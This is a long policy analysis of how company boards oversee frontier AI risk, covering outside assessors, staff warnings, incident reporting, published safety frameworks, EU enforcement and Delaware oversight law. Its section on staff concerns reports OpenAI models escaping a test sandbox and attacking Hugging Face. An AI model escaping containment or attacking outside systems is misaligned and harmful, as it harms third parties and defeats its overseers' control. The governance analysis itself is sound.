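
Auditors' limited ability is partly a hiring problem. An auditor with a background in accounting could confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was too easy, and an AI researcher may not know how to run an audit. Gomez and colleagues find that the best balance is a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material in-house, and the specialists are harder for executives to influence.

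The case for creating the function is persuasive, although there is little evidence that it reduces risk. The cost is small for a company with thousands of employees, and the main objection is that it would take up the time of busy safety staff. A developer can reduce that burden by starting with governance and systems and leaving most model testing to the evaluators who already do it.

### Outside assessors

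Outside assessors depend on the company for access, though not on its chief executive for promotion. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, takes no payment for its assessments, but developers have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use), according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

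METR's assessment of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can add. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling, while in the private version it expressed more uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but also described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

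In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report thus understated the acceleration without saying anything clearly false, which is how warnings are usually weakened. Anthropic's directors may well have read the private version, but if they read only the public one, they missed the private version's most important doubt.

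The terms of an assessment affect how useful it is to a board. METR assessed two parts of the same Anthropic risk report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the earlier review, but requested no redactions, and that METR did not change its conclusions. For the later assessment, which ran for about 11 weeks, METR saw much more information and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster.

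That is a reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but not from Anthropic's own directors. A board should receive an assessor's full report directly from the assessor, at the same time as the executives do. It should also hear preliminary findings, because a final review can take months. METR published its review of the mid-July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later.

OpenAI began a more permanent arrangement that month. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that the pilot falls far short of that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't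 be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to act, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

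Who the assessors report to matters even more for the board. OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution, and the assessors may publish their findings after the company redacts confidential information. NPR's account mentions no reporting line to the directors. If the assessors' findings go only to OpenAI's staff, the safety committee will hear about them from the managers whose work the assessors examined. The committee should meet directly with each of the four groups, and the assessors should be able to request a meeting without OpenAI's permission.

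### Staff who raise concerns

The people who test and monitor models may see a danger months before an auditor does. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reporting channels that staff use and that managers respond to appropriately. The Code does not require reports to reach the directors, while California's SB 53 requires this only once a quarter.

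An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how such warnings can fail to reach the board. During a cybersecurity test, the company's models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

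Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who remained anonymous. It is unclear whether the board's safety committee heard about any of this before July. If executives could close the matter themselves, the company needed a rule that sent rejected warnings on to the directors.

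The next dispute reached the committee only after the staff involved had lost their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it independently. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff could no longer tell which conduct was acceptable.

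The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. All three deny leaking concerns about monitoring to the press or any foul play in their dealings with METR.

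OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denies the dismissals had anything to do with safety warnings. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

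Outsiders cannot settle this, and OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. The safety committee is much better placed to settle it, because it can ask for the investigation file and interview both sides. It has a reason to look even if OpenAI is right about every violation, because staff who see colleagues leave abruptly and without a clear explanation may keep their own safety concerns to themselves. A board can lower that risk by requiring managers to notify its committee before they dismiss anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or who works with outside assessors. The committee would need enough time to ask questions, but it would not need a veto.

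### The regulator's deadline and the board's

According to Future of Life Institute (2025), Measure 9.3 of the Code requires a company to send a regulator a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The law firm BCLP says the first report is due within two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

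The Code requires that overseers have access to information and receive assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate, but no measure sets a deadline for telling the directors about an incident. The Code also makes responding to serious incidents part of the risk owner's job, so the executive whose work may have led to a breach manages the response and may well write the first account of it.

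Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that Larkfield already sells, and its security team discovers the theft the same day. The board's committee has just held its quarterly meeting and will not meet again for 90 days. Larkfield resolves the incident on day 60.

| Day | What the AI Office must receive | What the Code requires the board to receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0: theft and discovery | Nothing yet | Nothing |
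| 5 | First report | Nothing |
| 33 | First update | Nothing |
| 60: incident resolved | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 90: next committee meeting | Nothing new | Nothing specific to the incident |
| 120 | Final report | Nothing |

Somebody would almost certainly call the directors about a theft this serious, so the missing deadline matters more when it is unclear whether an event is serious. OpenAI's models were already escaping their sandbox in late May, and a manager could easily have treated that as a technical fault in a test. A near miss that harms nobody may not count as a serious incident under the Code. Constantin adds that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed, but the board would still have wanted to know what happened.

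Signatories to the Code of Practice could partly solve this problem by sending directors a copy of each report to the AI Office on the day they submit it. This would take little extra work because the reports already have to include a timeline, the harm caused, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories also have to keep the reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

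### What should trigger a report

Copies of official reports would still leave out near misses and rejected warnings, so a board needs its own list of events that staff must report. Gomez and colleagues suggest several triggers for extra audits that would work equally well for this list: safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability, a model crossing a set threshold, and a deployment without the required safety approvals. The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a few more. The deadlines below are proposals, and a company could reasonably choose others.

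| Event | Who informs the committee's chair | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident that the company must report to a regulator | Risk officer | 24 hours after discovery |
| A model escapes a test environment or gets around a safeguard, even if it does no harm | Head of security | 24 hours |
| A model crosses a risk limit, or the company cannot rule out that it has | Risk officer | Two days, and before wider use |
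| Managers plan to skip or overrule a required safety check | General counsel | Before the decision takes effect |
| Executives reject a serious safety warning from staff | Head of internal audit | Two days |
| An outside assessor disagrees with the company about a risk | The assessor | When the assessor tells management |

The person who sends each report should not benefit from delaying it and, for the same reason, should not need anyone's permission to send it. The first message can be short and incomplete, because the chair mainly needs to know that something has happened, and waiting for a full explanation gives people time to soften the message.

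Directors at a company that runs thousands of tests could receive so many alerts that they stop reading them. This is a good reason to send alerts only to the chair, who can decide whether to call a meeting, and to review the list of triggers after six months. If the chair still receives several alerts a week, the triggers may be too broad, or the company may have a problem that deserves the attention. The triggers give directors information without transferring any decisions, and executives can continue to handle the incident in the meantime, so they have little reason to feel that the board is managing the company for them.

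A list of triggers also leaves the board unable to tell whether a quiet month means that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. The risk officer could therefore send the chair a signed statement each month that lists the events or confirms there were none. A false statement would be much harder to explain afterwards than a failure to report an event.

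## What do developers' published frameworks say about their boards?

A board's list of reporting triggers would normally be an internal document, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had one. They have to judge a board's role mainly from developers' published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found in a study for the non-profit SaferAI that most of these frameworks gave boards very little to do. Some developers have since rewritten theirs, mostly to give directors more information rather than more decisions to make.

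### The SaferAI scores

The study covered the twelve companies that had published frameworks. The researchers gave each framework a percentage score on each of 65 criteria for good risk management and weighted the criteria by importance.

The median governance score was 20 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying from their competitors' frameworks.

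OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent for having a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Ten of the twelve scored zero for an oversight body outside the board. Seven scored zero for internal audit, even though experts had favored it in the 2023 survey.

The scores measure written commitments, and a developer's practice can be better or worse than its commitments. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a diligent committee of outside directors that meets every month, but its framework never mentions the committee. Larkfield would score zero or close to it. A rival could score 90 percent if its framework described an excellent committee, even if that committee never met.

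Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's high score reflects real activity. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's launch announcements do not disclose these delays, and the public testimony addresses the complaint that nobody had ever seen the committee use its power. The coalition calls the evidence limited.

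Scoring also involves judgement about how much credit a vague sentence about "oversight" deserves, and how much an audit function should count compared with a committee. Another team might easily have given Anthropic 40 percent instead of 25, but would have been much less likely to rank the bottom nine companies above OpenAI.

### OpenAI: two frameworks and an Irish board

OpenAI's score must be based largely on its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets the board reverse a release. The safety committee can also review decisions and require reports from company leaders. But the chief executive or a delegate decides first, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can make decisions without it. The directors are therefore the only people in the process whom the chief executive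 does not appoint.

Changes to the Preparedness Framework also go from the advisory group to the chief executive, with no stated board vote. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The board does not have to approve such a change, although executives most need a check on decisions like lowering a safeguard because of competition.

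In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU Code, so these two almost certainly prompted it.

Material updates to OpenAI's new framework go to the safety committee and the board of an Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days. The company's legal team runs the process. The committee's role is weaker than the approval role OpenAI gave it in 2024, because managers could now adopt a change the committee disliked.

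The second change concerns who oversees risk under EU rules. OpenAI says that OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of its most capable models in the EU, and that this company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". A subsidiary therefore answers for models that its parent group develops. The Irish directors can presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, which would be a serious step, but they are badly placed to influence a training run in California.

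It is also unclear whether the arrangement meets the Code's preset condition for oversight, because the full board of a subsidiary is not obviously a specific committee or an independent body. OpenAI could argue that the nonprofit's safety committee is the independent body, or that the Irish board satisfies the basic requirement without relying on the presumption.

OpenAI's public framework omits several things that a board would want. It does not name an executive responsible for systemic risk or a separate executive to monitor that risk. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to draft a plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework, but it does not promise to send the assessment to directors. Its description of incident response covers notifying "appropriate internal teams" and the authorities but does not mention the board.

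OpenAI does not seem to have published its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December. Most of the current document dates from December 2023 and, as Constantin reported, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI could easily use the rewrite to require the safety committee's consent to changes in the risk limits.

### Anthropic: the board approves the policy

Anthropic's board has the clearest role in approving a framework. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Executives therefore cannot change the policy on their own, even when a model is close to one of its thresholds.

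The board has less influence over individual models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The two executives approve it and decide on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models, then promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. Including the feedback is useful because it lets directors see objections that the executives rejected, though only after the decision.

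As an exception, the board and the trust must approve any risk report in which comparisons with rivals' models play a "major" role. The only people the policy names to judge whether the role is major are the executives who would be seeking approval. The trust's approval adds a second check that few boards have.

Even when a report goes to external review, Anthropic's directors may vote before they hear from the reviewers. Anthropic shares the report with the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete external reviews before the board's review and says it may require this later.

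Anthropic's policy is better on staff warnings. The board receives quarterly updates on reports that the company may have broken the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the policy does not require either to go to the board.

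Anthropic's wording has become stronger in some places and weaker in others since the SaferAI study. The rewrite of February 2026 introduced the risk reports but dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. In April, the trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, and a right to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). In July, Anthropic stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees. That may be sensible for security, but fewer people can now notice if a report to the directors leaves something out.

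Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, the board was to approve evaluations in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic was right that directors should not have to approve every new test, but they could still have approved the standard that the tests had to meet.

GovAI suggests requiring the board's sign-off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level, which it considers a better use of the board's time. According to the commentary, this kind of commitment would demand relatively little and would meaningfully increase accountability. Anthropic has not adopted it in any of the four later versions.

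The new laws do not explain most of these changes. Anthropic justified the February rewrite by citing its competitors, not any legal requirement. It covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, and describes much of that document as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. OpenAI also kept its own policy and added one for legal compliance. A reader who opens only one document from either company can easily misunderstand what its directors do.

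### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls this section "thin". It judges the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

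According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, when Google DeepMind has to make a safety case for a model, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it before general release. The phrase could mean Alphabet's board, but it probably means a group of managers, because Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases.

Some members of Alphabet's board sit on Google's AGI Futures Council alongside senior managers. They can hear about risks from the people who run the lab and question them directly. But the council complements the launch reviews instead of deciding them, and because it includes managers, it is a poor substitute for a committee of outside directors.

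The Code may have prompted Google DeepMind's new section on governance. The framework's overview uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" and the Code's term "Safety and Security Frameworks". Google DeepMind evidently had the EU rules in mind, but it may have had other reasons for adding the section.

The table lists the SaferAI scores alongside directors' roles as described in the companies' own documents. In December 2025, METR listed Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the twelve companies with published policies. SB 53 has since required large developers to publish their internal governance practices, so a low score from that month may no longer be fair.

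| Company | Score for a board risk committee, December 2025 | Directors' role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | No stated vote on either framework; the safety committee can require reports; the board can reverse a release |
| Anthropic | 25% | The board approves policy changes, receives risk reports and must approve some of them; the policy gives it no express power to reverse a release |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | Some Alphabet directors sit on a council with senior managers; an internal forum approves releases |
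| Meta | 10% or less | Little or nothing on a board risk committee when scored |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | Little or nothing on a board risk committee when scored |
| Amazon | 10% or less | Little or nothing on a board risk committee when scored |
| xAI | 10% or less | Little or nothing on a board risk committee when scored |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | No published framework in December 2025 |

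### Weaker promises to pause

A board can hold executives to a framework only if the framework commits them to something. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The Index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

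Directors have a harder job when a company's pledge to pause depends on what its competitors do. If the pledge is firm, a director can ask whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the company has paused. If it is conditional, the director must also judge how capable and how well protected rivals' models are, mostly from information gathered by the company's own executives, who will usually find it easy to argue that another developer is being less careful. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring the board and the trust to approve such arguments, and OpenAI would do well to adopt the same rule.

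The Index also grades companies on governance and accountability, which covers more than boards. The best of the nine companies received a B, and four received an F. These grades are consistent with SaferAI's low scores, but they do not independently confirm that boards are weak, because a company could receive a poor grade for other reasons.

### What silence can show

If a public framework does not mention the board, the fuller version sent to the AI Office may still describe a role for it. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a summary of such a document, so the full version may well name the risk owner and monitor, which the public one does not.

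Companies also describe their boards outside their frameworks. The governance section of Anthropic's policy does not mention the board's safety and risk committee, which appears in the company's filing for its share sale. A reader of the policy alone would not have known that the committee existed. A board's power to overrule managers ordinarily comes from company law, so a framework need not state it.

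If a developer doesn't publicly describe an active role for its board, that is some evidence that the board doesn't have one. The evidence is stronger when most developers with active boards say so. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 developers have active boards and 40 of those 50 say so publicly. Of the 60 silent developers, ten, or one in six, have an active board. If only 15 of the 50 say so, 85 developers are silent and 35 of those, or about 41 percent, have an active board. In both cases a silent developer is less likely than average to have an active board, but it isn't safe to assume that it has none.

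Leaving the board out of a framework published for California deserves more weight than leaving it out of an EU summary, because SB 53 specifically requires large developers to describe their approach to internal governance. A company with a strong board committee therefore has an obvious reason to mention it. The company might omit the committee to avoid making a promise the state could enforce, but then the public has no commitment to rely on, whatever the directors do in private.

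Developers could remove most of this doubt with a short paragraph naming the directors who approve the framework, the reports they receive and the releases they can stop. This information would not help a hacker or a competitor, so security and trade secrets are poor reasons for leaving it out.

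## Who can enforce these duties?

Companies have more reason to follow a safety framework if somebody can penalise them for ignoring it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that mishandle systemic risk, but it cannot fine their directors. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for making no honest attempt to oversee a central risk. These lawsuits rarely succeed, and people harmed by a dangerous model cannot bring them.

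### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, which exercises the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, will usually begin by questioning a company. It can request documents and information to check whether the company complies with the AI Act. According to *Article 91*, the European Commission's online guide to that article, it may hold a structured dialogue with the company before requesting information. It could request a board committee's minutes, which would show whether the committee had ever discussed a particular model.

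The Office can also test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company may have to give the testers access to the model's weights and source code, on the same terms as its own employees. It may also have to switch off any logs that would record what the testers did.

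If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request new safeguards. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* explains. Its general power to request steps towards compliance is less useful for board oversight because it covers only Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. That power does not cover Article 55, the basis of the Code's Commitment 8, so the Commission has no obvious power to order a company to create a risk committee. The Commission could still fine the company for breaching Article 55. It might also accept a promise to reorganise as a way of reducing systemic risk, and make that promise binding.

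*EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the maximum fine from 2 August 2026 at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent is the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. When a subsidiary such as OpenAI Ireland is the provider, the Commission and the company may well disagree about whether the whole group's turnover counts.

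The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, which matters more than any fine if the harm would be irreversible.

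The main 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left these powers over models unchanged. It put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For those systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. These inspections concern the rules for AI systems, while systemic risk comes under the rules for models. But the Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, so an inspector who found evidence of a neglected risk committee could arguably pass it to colleagues who supervise models.

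So far the Office has mostly asked questions, and it does not appear to have fined any model provider yet.

### What happens to a company that ignores Measure 8.1?

If Larkfield signed the Code but never decided who oversees systemic risk, the AI Office could not fine it for that alone, because the Code is voluntary. The Office would have to show that Larkfield had breached the Act itself, most likely the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Larkfield could reply that its tests were thorough and its safeguards worked, whoever was in charge. That would be a respectable defence if true, but a poor one if staff had skipped an important test and nobody could say who was responsible for noticing.

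Larkfield would also lose much of the benefit of signing. According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Office takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and a company that ignored its commitments would be unlikely to get a lower one. The Office said that in the Code's first year it would assume signatories who had not yet implemented everything were acting in good faith, but that it would fully enforce the rules from August 2026. If Larkfield answered a formal request by describing a committee that did not exist, it could also be fined separately for the false answer.

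A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has to justify its own arrangements to the Office. Latham & Watkins expects the Office may in practice look for standards comparable to the Code's, although holding non-signatories to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary status. The Office would also judge Meta and Larkfield under the same article, so the practical difference between them is smaller than it seems.

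### Delaware's duty of oversight

When directors' neglect causes the company a loss, such as a fine, Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages from this derivative suit go to the company.

The duty of oversight takes its modern form from a case about Caremark, a health care company that had apparently paid doctors for referring patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether a settlement with the directors was fair, which depended on the strength of the case against them. He found the case very weak because the directors had tried to keep the company within the law, even though they had failed to foresee the disaster. The company had written rules on contracts with doctors, and lawyers reviewed those rules most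 years. It also had an internal audit plan, and a board committee had received an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls.

Allen wrote that directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court quoted that standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which treats such a failure as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty to the company. This matters because many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law does not let a charter protect them from paying for disloyalty. Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then deliberately ignoring it.

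For years shareholders almost always lost these cases at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) showed that they could get further. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received ten positive tests for the bacteria in 2014. The board's minutes for that year mention sanitation only once, to record that an audit had gone well. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

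The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its factories and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine, writing for the state's Supreme Court, replied that this showed only what managers were doing. Because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream, the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it directly. The court allowed the shareholder to gather evidence, which is further than most such claims get, but it did not decide whether the directors were liable.

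Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that none of the Boeing board's five committees had the job of overseeing aircraft safety, though the audit committee was responsible for risk. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the board's first call about it was optional, and in February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation. A second aircraft crashed in March. The board created a safety committee only in April, after regulators had grounded the fleet. Boeing's lawyers argued that the directors had monitored the regulator's certification of the aircraft, but Zurn found that they had done so mainly to track production and revenue.

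Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds, the missing system and the ignored warnings. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. Companies usually insure their directors against such claims, so directors do not necessarily pay a large settlement themselves.

A more recent case shows how much an honest attempt still protects directors. Shareholders of TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sued its directors after a federal regulator accused the company of violating an earlier order about its marketing. The Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most of these cases, dismissed the claim in 2024. The directors had known about the order and overseen efforts to comply with it. The regulator considered those efforts inadequate, but that did not mean the directors had acted in bad faith.

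### Could an AI developer's directors be liable?

*Marchand* invites a comparison with AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that a company whose operations increasingly run through AI agents may be in a similar position to Blue Bell if those agents create risks central to its business and nothing brings them to the board. For a frontier developer and systemic risk, the argument has four premises:

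- The risk is central to the company's business.
- The law requires the company to manage it.
- The board had no system for learning about it.
- The directors acted in bad faith.

The argument that systemic risk is central to the business is strongest for a company that sells little besides access to its models, since one catastrophe could end most of its sales. A sceptic can answer that ice cream contaminated with listeria is worthless to everyone, whereas a model that could help somebody build a weapon is still useful to millions of customers who would never ask it to. That objection is weaker now that a regulator can take the model off the market, but it carries more weight at a group like Alphabet, which has other large businesses. However, Boeing also had several businesses, with commercial aircraft bringing in about 62 percent of its revenue in 2017, and Zurn readily treated aircraft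 safety as critical to the whole company.

Until recently, it was doubtful that the law required developers to manage systemic risk. The AI Act and SB 53 now clearly regulate it, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027. However, Delaware courts distinguish breaking the law from taking a business risk that turns out badly. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, on which the bank lost billions of dollars. The bank's investments were unwise but legal, and judges do not want to punish directors for taking such risks. If a developer obeys every AI law but releases a model that causes a disaster, its directors could also argue that they took a legal business risk.

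The distinction is hard to apply under SB 53, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework to stricter safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test. If managers skip the safeguards, they have broken the law, and the directors' duty includes overseeing their compliance. If the framework sets no clear limit and the board knowingly accepts a grave risk, a court would more likely see a business judgement, so vague frameworks protect directors as well as companies.

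Most large developers could easily rebut a claim that their board had no reporting system. OpenAI has a safety committee, Anthropic's board receives risk reports, and SB 53 requires large developers to share certain staff complaints with directors every quarter. Even Larkfield's original arrangement, in which the full board discussed systemic risk twice a year, would probably be enough if the discussions were genuine. It did not meet the Code's preset conditions, but Delaware courts ask whether directors tried, and leave the design of the system largely to them. Strine cites a claim against General Motors that failed, although people had died, because the shareholders were really complaining that the reporting system should have been better.

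Good reporting to the board makes it easier to argue that directors ignored a warning. A board that reads a tester's complaint about a dangerous model and does nothing is in a worse position than one whose managers hid the complaint. Directors cannot avoid this risk by choosing to know less, since having no reporting system is also a breach. The sensible course is for the board to discuss each serious warning and record what it decided and why.

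Bad faith is the hardest element to prove. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and directors can easily make honest mistakes about AI risk because experts disagree about how dangerous current models are. A director who reads the evidence, hears from both sides and votes for release has probably acted in good faith, even if the decision was terrible.

A court can infer bad faith when a board has done nothing at all, as at Blue Bell. The evidence at Boeing was more direct, because a director's emails after the second crash suggested that the board knew it should have been reviewing safety. Shareholders would now have more trouble getting such emails before they sue, because a 2025 amendment to Delaware's statute generally limits their inspection of company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

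Even if all four premises hold, the claim belongs to the company. Before shareholders can pursue it, they normally have to show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit was about the money Boeing had lost. Similarly, victims of an AI disaster might sue the developer for their injuries under other laws, but they could not sue its directors for poor oversight. Any compensation the developer paid them would count as part of its loss. If the victims won no compensation and the company suffered no other loss, there would be nothing to recover in a derivative suit.

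The argument works against a board that ignores systemic risk, which no large developer's board can now safely do. It is much weaker against a board that pays some attention but makes bad decisions, which is the more likely failure. It also works only after the harm, so its main value is that directors who fear it may set up an oversight system beforehand.

### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so section 365 of the Delaware Code requires their directors to balance profit against outsiders' interests and a stated public benefit. In principle, this addresses a central weakness of the duty of oversight, because directors must consider harm to outsiders even when it costs the company nothing.

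The same section makes the duty hard to enforce. It gives outsiders no rights against the directors, even if they stand to lose a great deal. A balancing decision is valid if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Under the rules that protect directors from damages, a director without a conflict who strikes the wrong balance has not acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise.

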